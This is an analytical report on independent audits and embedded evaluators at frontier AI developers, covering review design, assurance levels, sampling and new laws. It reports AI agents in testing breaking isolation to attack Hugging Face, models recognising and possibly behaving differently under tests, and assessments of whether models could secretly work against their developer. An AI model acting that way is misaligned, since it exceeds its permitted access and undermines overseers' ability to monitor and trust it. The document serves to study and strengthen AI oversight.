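In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a yearly review of its procedures and, in some circumstances, an external review of its Risk Reports. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) concludes that a compliance review can make a company more likely to follow its framework and can reassure staff and outsiders, but that it also costs money, may expose secrets and may damage the company's reputation. The paper divides the design of a review into six questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. Anthropic's two promises differ considerably, and applying the six questions to its policy helps to explain how.

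| Design question | Yearly review of procedures | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | A third party, with no stated qualifications | Experienced evaluators with no financial interest in Anthropic, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves |
| What may the reviewer see? | Not stated | The report with few or no redactions, and some answers to follow-up questions |
| What does the reviewer assess? | Whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments | Whether the report gives enough information, reasons soundly and redacts fairly |
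| What becomes public? | Not stated | The reviewer's written findings, without confidential details |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | Not stated | The reviewer recommends ways to reduce risk, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them |
| When does it happen? | About once a year | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report |

The yearly review excludes "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company published each Risk Report on time, obtained the right signatures and briefed the Trust, and still not know whether the reports were correct.

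The external review covers much more. The reviewer may dispute any of the report's key claims, including the claim that the benefits justify the risks, so the review can also address whether the risks are acceptable. But Anthropic has to commission this review only if the Trust requests it or if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI describes as a very high bar. The timing also weakens the review, because the chief executive has already approved the report when Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that. The company says it will work towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but for now their comments may arrive after the main decision. Anthropic says it regards the whole practice as an experiment.

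In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would bring in third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities or attack its safeguards if it judged that a release called for this and good testers were available. These tests could show what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but they might not show whether OpenAI had followed the rest of its framework. In its own 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said only that it might involve outside experts.

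### Is acceptability a question for an auditor?

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and leaves investors to decide whether to buy its shares. An AI auditor could similarly report how much risk remained, and how sure it was, without judging whether the risk was worth taking. But unlike investors, people at risk from an epidemic cannot each make their own choice, so a legislature or a representative panel would have to choose for them.

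For now, if an auditor doesn't say whether the public should bear a risk, the developer decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose. The decision therefore rests mostly with people whose company profits from the risk.

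An AI auditor could warn readers if a risk exceeded a limit that a public body had set in advance. Accountants have to give a similar warning if they seriously doubt that a company can survive the coming year, but they aren't asked to judge whether it should. The AI auditor likewise wouldn't need a mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public body would have set the limit.

An audit can also test the developer's reasoning, which often depends on facts more than values. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected tendencies to act against its intentions. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular ways it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each of these four grounds alone supports only "unlikely"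 or "somewhat unlikely". If they were independent and each cut the odds to a quarter, together they would cut the odds to 1/256 of the original figure. If they all shared a blind spot, together they might lower the odds little more than one would alone. Anthropic acknowledges a possible blind spot of this kind, since its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An auditor could investigate how much of the argument would still hold if they did, without taking a view on how much risk society should accept.

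### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust, so it can draw a stronger conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack |
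| 2: moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, and interviews across departments | That the areas it samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
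| 4: very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, inspections of hardware and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Limited assurance can detect dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It cannot detect anything the company hides. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a check an audit. With moderate assurance, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its policies with what staff actually do, so they can detect negligence and cherry-picked results but would probably still miss fraud. Even high assurance would not satisfy a very sceptical outsider when the stakes were extreme. Very high assurance draws on how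 arms-control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think that countries such as the United States and China might need it to check that the other is complying with an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already provide it and it adds something to a company's self-assessment. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend moderate assurance as the next goal. Auditors at that level draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves, and look beyond a single system to the company's practices. In January 2026, they expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year if the industry invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

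Cost is not the main obstacle, since even the most expensive audits would take a tiny fraction of a leading developer's revenue. By one very rough estimate, limited assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, moderate assurance $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

High and very high assurance require techniques that nobody has yet made to work at full scale. To rule out a secret training run, for example, an auditor would have to account for a company's use of computing power in great detail, which is still technically difficult. Auditors and developers would also need secure environments in which each could keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use. High assurance also depends on institutions that are missing. It calls for several accredited auditors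 paid by someone other than the developer, and Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation scheme. They guessed that high assurance might be ready in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if substantial investment began soon.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how access affects what an audit can establish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report, drew on evidence that included a draft of one of Anthropic's internal reviews and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier assessment. METR used this material to find weaknesses in an argument, but it depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. Its later study inside the company came closer to moderate assurance, but only on one subject.

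### Who picks the sample

Auditors cannot read everything, so much of their work depends on samples. Suppose a developer made 3,000 decisions to which its safety rules applied, such as whether to let an employee use a model without filters. An auditor draws 60 of them at random and finds that all 60 followed the rules. If 5 per cent of the developer's decisions had broken the rules, the chance of finding no breaches in the sample would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of breaches is below about 5 per cent. If the auditor had sampled 300 decisions and found no breaches, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9 per cent. When a sample contains no breaches, dividing three by its size gives nearly the same limit.

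If the company picks the 60 decisions, the auditor can't infer such a limit. The auditor knows only that at least 60 decisions followed the rules, and the other 2,940, or 98 per cent of the total, could all have broken them. A larger sample hardly helps if the company still picks it, because even with 300 good decisions, 90 per cent of the total could be breaches.

A random sample also covers only the list it is drawn from. No sample of Anthropic's conversations with customers, however large, would have revealed the gap in its biological-weapons filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine random sampling with other safeguards, at least for the highest levels of assurance. Auditors would compare private documents with public ones, employees would have protected ways to report omissions, and records of computing power could reveal a system missing from the list. If a company refused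 access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can when they cannot get the evidence they need.

Even an honest sample from a complete list has two further limits. First, auditors miss some breaches. If an auditor recognises only half of the breaches it examines, 60 apparently clean decisions establish only that the true rate is below about 10 per cent. Second, a low rate is little reassurance when a single decision can do enormous harm. If the breach rate among 3,000 decisions is below 1 per cent, there could still be almost 30 breaches, and one of them could be the release of a dangerous model. An auditor should examine every decision of that importance and sample the rest.

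### What present tests can show

Sampling decisions works well for checking compliance, at least when the written rule is clear, because each decision either followed the rule or did not. Effectiveness is harder to establish because an auditor has to infer from tests how a model will behave in untested conditions.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, presents the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes three possible functions for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, judging whether the tests measure the right thing, or tracing the reasoning from the results to the decision. In robustness work, they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, which is useful but closer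 to consultancy than to auditing.

Trying to confirm a developer's test results can reveal weaknesses in the tests. A test of what a model knows about pathogens may measure ordinary microbiology and show little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A hacking contest may reward skill at puzzles. When assessors repeat a test, they sometimes find that slightly rewording a question changes the result. The Forum suggests that they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which is sensible when time is short.

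But the Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to a developer's internal work, and leaves broader auditing and legal compliance out of its report. It also describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors, and how deep the assessment should go, based on what they expect to learn. A developer that controls the timing and depth of an assessment has, in effect, picked the 60 decisions itself.

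Evaluators are cautious about what their results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Each step from a single model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variation.

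METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration has a related limitation. According to Scripps News, it concerned how quickly the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks", while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Models may improve faster at tasks with clear instructions and answers than at other tasks.

A more basic difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves differently in tests, even 300 safe answers to randomly chosen questions are not a random sample of its behaviour in use. An auditor could not use them to set an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves outside tests.

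Evaluators still see value in testing. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term aims of their own. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. Tests can also prove that a danger exists much more easily than they can prove its absence. If an evaluator gets a model to produce working instructions for an attack, that one result shows that the safeguard failed, without any statistical analysis.

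Premise 4 is therefore stronger for compliance than for effectiveness. An auditor with good access can establish what a company did and discover many safeguards that do not work, but can rarely establish that a safeguard will keep working against people and models trying to defeat it.

### Audit as ritual

Readers of an audit may not notice its limits. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that many audits are "rituals of verification", which reassure people without telling them much. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Outsiders can seldom tell a good audit from a bad one, so they are reassured simply because an audit took place. Auditors cannot easily measure the quality of teaching or medical care, so they examine an organisation's systems for controlling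 quality. The organisation then puts effort into producing records that an auditor can check, which sometimes takes effort away from the work itself. When something goes wrong anyway, people usually demand more auditing.

An auditor could verify every entry in an AI developer's log of safety meetings and approvals without finding out whether its filters stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's yearly review of procedures is especially open to Power's objection because it sets outcomes aside. A Karachi garment factory received its certificate three weeks before it caught fire, which shows how much false comfort certification can give.

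A clean audit report can reassure readers without informing them. Suppose half of all developers have a serious fault in their safeguards, and an auditor passes every sound company and 95 per cent of the faulty ones. A clean report from this auditor would lower a reader's estimate that a particular company is faulty from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. If the auditor still passed every sound company but caught 80 per cent of the faulty ones, a clean report with the same wording would lower the estimate to about 17 per cent.

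Stating the level of assurance partly answers Power's criticism. A reader who sees that an auditor spent three weeks querying one model, and took the company's other statements on trust, can give the report the modest weight it deserves. A bare certificate leaves out these details. Stating them also gives the auditor less opportunity to imply that it checked more than it did.

Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. A certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how the company offers it, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of these changed materially. Auditors would reassess slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

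METR's reassuring finding about automated research at Anthropic shows why this is needed. METR clearly dated the finding to the models of 15 July but published it sixteen weeks later, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. If the finding had also carried an expiry condition tied to that threshold, readers would have known on 10 November that they could no longer rely on it until someone had checked again.

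Neither remedy is complete. Experts have not agreed on how large a change in a model should cancel a certificate, and if the rule is too strict, certificates will lapse so often that people stop paying attention. A company could advertise that it had passed an audit and put the assurance level in small print. The levels could also become a formality, since they describe how much access an auditor had and how long it spent, and a lazy auditor can do poor work even with excellent access.

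The unannounced checks in Gujarat suggest testing the auditors as a further remedy. For AI, a public body could arrange with a few senior people at a developer to plant harmless faults, such as a filter switched off on a channel that carries only artificial conversations, or a missing signature in a file of approvals. The body would then publish how many faults each auditor found. If an auditor found nine out of ten, readers would have a reason to take its next clean report seriously, though the planted faults would have to resemble real ones and the developer's staff would have to keep them secret.

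## A test case: outside assessors working inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both began admitting these assessors in the second half of 2026, and enough of the terms are public to judge them by premises 2, 3 and 4. The companies negotiated the terms themselves, so the terms also indicate how much scrutiny a developer will accept when it has a say.

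### Six days to investigate an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

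Their report, published on 26 August, described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators would each have had to read about eight items a minute to read it all in six eight-hour days. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

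The public learned more about the incident than it would have from OpenAI alone. But the investigators could not check most of the evidence themselves, so their report supports the broad account of what happened better than the details. They also depended on OpenAI for permission to continue, and needed a new invitation after the first two days and another after that. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, does not need an airline's goodwill to finish examining the wreckage.

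### Three weeks with OpenAI's code

METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, from 21 July to 11 August. A Reuters story carried by CNA reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

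The assessors found several weaknesses in the monitoring. This is good evidence for premise 4, because someone testing OpenAI's public products could hardly have found faults in a system that only OpenAI's staff use. The two researchers had at most 32 working days between them, so their access mattered more than the amount of work they did. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, which they could have done in a short return visit.

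OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. There are good reasons not to publish the weaknesses of a monitoring system in detail. However, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. Readers need to know whether a company has removed anything to judge whether a summary is complete. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

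### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

That phrase matters because an employee can search for a document nobody thought to hand over, or ask a colleague why a test stopped early.

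Six days later, the industry group for evaluators proposed what such access should involve. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make any reward depend on their findings.
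- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only for a limited time and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The developer does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues if they reach such conclusions.
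- Evaluators can see what senior employees doing comparable work can see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would all benefit from better access. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have less to gain.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The arrangement seems to fail the Forum's first condition, because Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its products. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

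The companies were less open in private than their chief executives had sounded. In October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to rivals. That worry is reasonable because METR now works with both companies and evaluators sometimes take jobs at developers. It justifies restricting what evaluators may reveal about a company's methods, but not controlling their conclusions about its safety.

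### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first agreement to give an outside evaluator employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

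Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

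These terms come close to meeting most of the Forum's conditions. The company compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and its task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

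Anthropic has good reason to be careful with that subject, because a badly edited review could help someone make a weapon. But narrow redactions, like those it accepts from METR, could remove the dangerous details. Requiring its permission to publish also lets the company hold back a review that is merely embarrassing. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and more freedom to publish after the current one.

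Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models began well before the pledge and was separate from it, Sam McCandlish wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. The study is still the best available example of what extended inside access to a developer can produce.

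This case shows why it matters whether assessors can publish results about models that a company uses but has not released. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR got 1.9 using the same index of test results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. An assessor who could publish results only about released models would have had to leave out the higher figure.

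The study also benefited from informal evidence, including casual polls on the company's internal Slack in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. An assessor inside a company needs to hear what employees believe, but also needs other data to compare it with.

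METR saw no major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following year, but was not confident about this. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside specialists cannot help resolve a question on which METR changed its mind several times during the study.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, shortly after California sued the company over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which the company signed in September.

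| Assessor | What it examines | Extent of the work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while OpenAI trains them | Continuing work with OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
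| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One very large training run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

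The work has grown considerably since the summer. Six people working for four months amounts to roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 32 in the pilot and 18 on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. The scope is still narrow, because METR may set its own priorities only within a single run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October.

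Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and will help OpenAI find and correct undesirable behaviour during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent check on them.

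Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will pay for computing and supply devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff may read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can ask for more access as they go along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

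The next table compares how much control the company keeps over Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, and over METR at Anthropic.

| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with employees | Approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues |
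| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| Publication | Two reports; information from employees needs further confirmation | One report, with no results about internal-only models | METR's own assessments, with no company veto |
| Disputes | Apollo may explain how a redaction or refusal limits its conclusions | Transluce may appeal to executives and to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation | METR may publicly question a redaction |

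Transluce's right to appeal is unusually useful because the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Transluce may take a concern directly to the committee if talking to managers doesn't help, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. If Transluce discovered something alarming about an internal model, people with the power to act would know about it, even though the public would not.

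Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI still controls access, but readers will be able to see how it uses that control. If OpenAI refused to share records of a particular test, for example, readers could give less weight to any reassuring conclusion about that test.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

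Apollo has agreed not to publish information it hears in conversation unless that information is confirmed. For example, if an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal statement that the information is correct. Apollo can also establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs if it has access to them. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish the information itself.

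The rule has some advantages. Engineers can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the accuracy of what Apollo publishes. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, although auditing standards do not let them rely on those statements alone.

But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitor, their managers could probably guess who had talked. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, NPR reports that the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a manager's mistake would have good reason to keep quiet.

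A refusal to attest may also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI might refuse in order to protect an innocent secret. Suppose 20 per cent of Apollo's requests concern something damaging, and OpenAI refuses 60 per cent of those requests but only 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If OpenAI refused a request, there would then be a 60 per cent chance that the information was damaging. If OpenAI refused half of the harmless requests instead, that chance would be only about 23 per cent, barely above the original 20 per cent. A company that often refuses harmless requests can therefore make its refusals almost uninformative. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

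### Measuring the terms against the evaluators' own standard

The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, is older than the Forum's letter on embedded assessors and covers outside evaluations in general. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Transluce hosted the Forum's launch, and a Transluce employee chairs the Forum, so Transluce will be reporting against a standard it helped to establish.

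Transluce does fairly well on the points easiest to check. AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and OpenAI is paying Transluce no fee. Transluce's six weeks also exceed the 20 working days that AEF-1 suggests, even allowing for the late-December holidays.

The Forum's conditions for embedding are stricter, and Transluce's agreement fails some of them. Transluce says its access is not equivalent to a senior employee's. OpenAI may ask for redactions of any "non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an assessor learns inside the company, while the Forum would allow redactions only to protect particular interests. The ban on results about internal-only models also conflicts with the Forum's call for evaluators to publish their findings. Transluce's access to the safety committee, however, closely matches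 what the Forum asked for.

Passing AEF-1 may not mean much if the standard has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares it with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals and finds it much weaker, despite its length. For example, AEF-1 covers people who work on an evaluation while employed by the company or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left such a job or are about to take one. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

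One evaluator in METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. METR correctly answered "No" to the standard's checklist question about simultaneous employment. The standard did not require it to mention the talks in that answer, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist truthfully without disclosing them.

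An assessor's ties to a competitor can also be a problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. But AEF-1's clause against control covers only the company being evaluated, so a rival could in principle control the evaluator without breaking that clause. Bak-Coleman accepts that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drugmaker join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

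These gaps would be easy to close. AEF-1 could cover jobs, consulting and job offers over, say, four years, and could extend the clause on control to competitors. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to deal with. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader access, but have not settled the details. This plan is promising for premise 4, since Transluce could learn more the second time, but less helpful for premise 3, because Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding what to offer it next.

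### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks talking to staff is important because it shows assessors what they have overlooked.

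Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors themselves have published most of the terms it criticises.

Mowshowitz is more positive. He considers all four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. But he agrees that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise, and points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge. The Accord calls only for working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which is much easier than granting employee-like access.

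OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

No binding standard exists, as Anthropic also noted in September. But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced the agreements, and Altman's own phrase set a fairly clear standard. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI can't easily argue that such access is impractical. It could argue that it needs time to introduce new security precautions, which would be a good reason to start with a small pilot.

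The claim that access will deepen is more plausible. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but Apollo and Transluce can now explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Outsiders can test the claim again in early 2027, when Transluce's second assessment is due. If OpenAI still limits Transluce to a handful of models and approved researchers then, the restrictions will be hard to explain as early problems with a new arrangement.

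### Whom the assessors answer to

The agreements do more to satisfy premises 3 and 4 than premise 2. A published report gives the people at risk some account of what a developer is doing, and lets other specialists criticise the assessor. But the people at risk had no part in choosing the assessors or what they assessed. Even the Forum's conditions, which are meant to protect evaluators from developers, include no role for anyone else who might want to question an evaluator's priorities.

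OpenAI says its first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Both subjects are important, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework as a whole, or whether its products could help someone make a biological weapon. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an audit of safety commitments because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

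A developer could give the public some influence without revealing any secrets. It could reserve one assessment a year for a question chosen by a panel from outside the industry, and let the assessor answer it on the same terms as its other assessments.

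## What the law adds: licences, registers and consequences

No law obliges OpenAI to invite Transluce back in 2027 or to fix the faults Transluce finds. According to premise 5, an auditor's findings can have consequences, but a contract is a weak basis for those consequences because the audited company can let it lapse. A legislature can require developers to have audits, decide who may carry them out, set the auditor's duties, and attach penalties or other effects to the findings.

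A law can do any of these without the others. California will register auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one, while Illinois will require large developers to do so. The table compares six recent instruments. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that a government approves to check AI developers.

| Instrument | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may audit? | What must the auditor do? | What can follow from the findings? |
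|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | No | An independent auditor that the company finds | Assess whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's board oversees repairs |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | No | Registered auditors from 2029, some of them also designated as IVOs | Follow independence rules and report to the company | A court may consider the audit if someone sues |
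| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Yearly from 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party that the developer hires | Check compliance | Fines of up to $3 million for violating the law |
| Connecticut's pilot, enacted in spring 2026 | No | Up to five verifiers that the state approves | Check compliance with state AI and privacy laws | Some legal protection for the company |
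| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Yes, with stricter checks on the largest developers | Licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Judge whether safeguards are adequate, as well as checking compliance | Fines, and a government order to suspend a model |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Outside tests of some models, for companies that sign | Qualified evaluators that the company appoints | Test the model | The company weighs the results, and regulators can enforce the underlying law |

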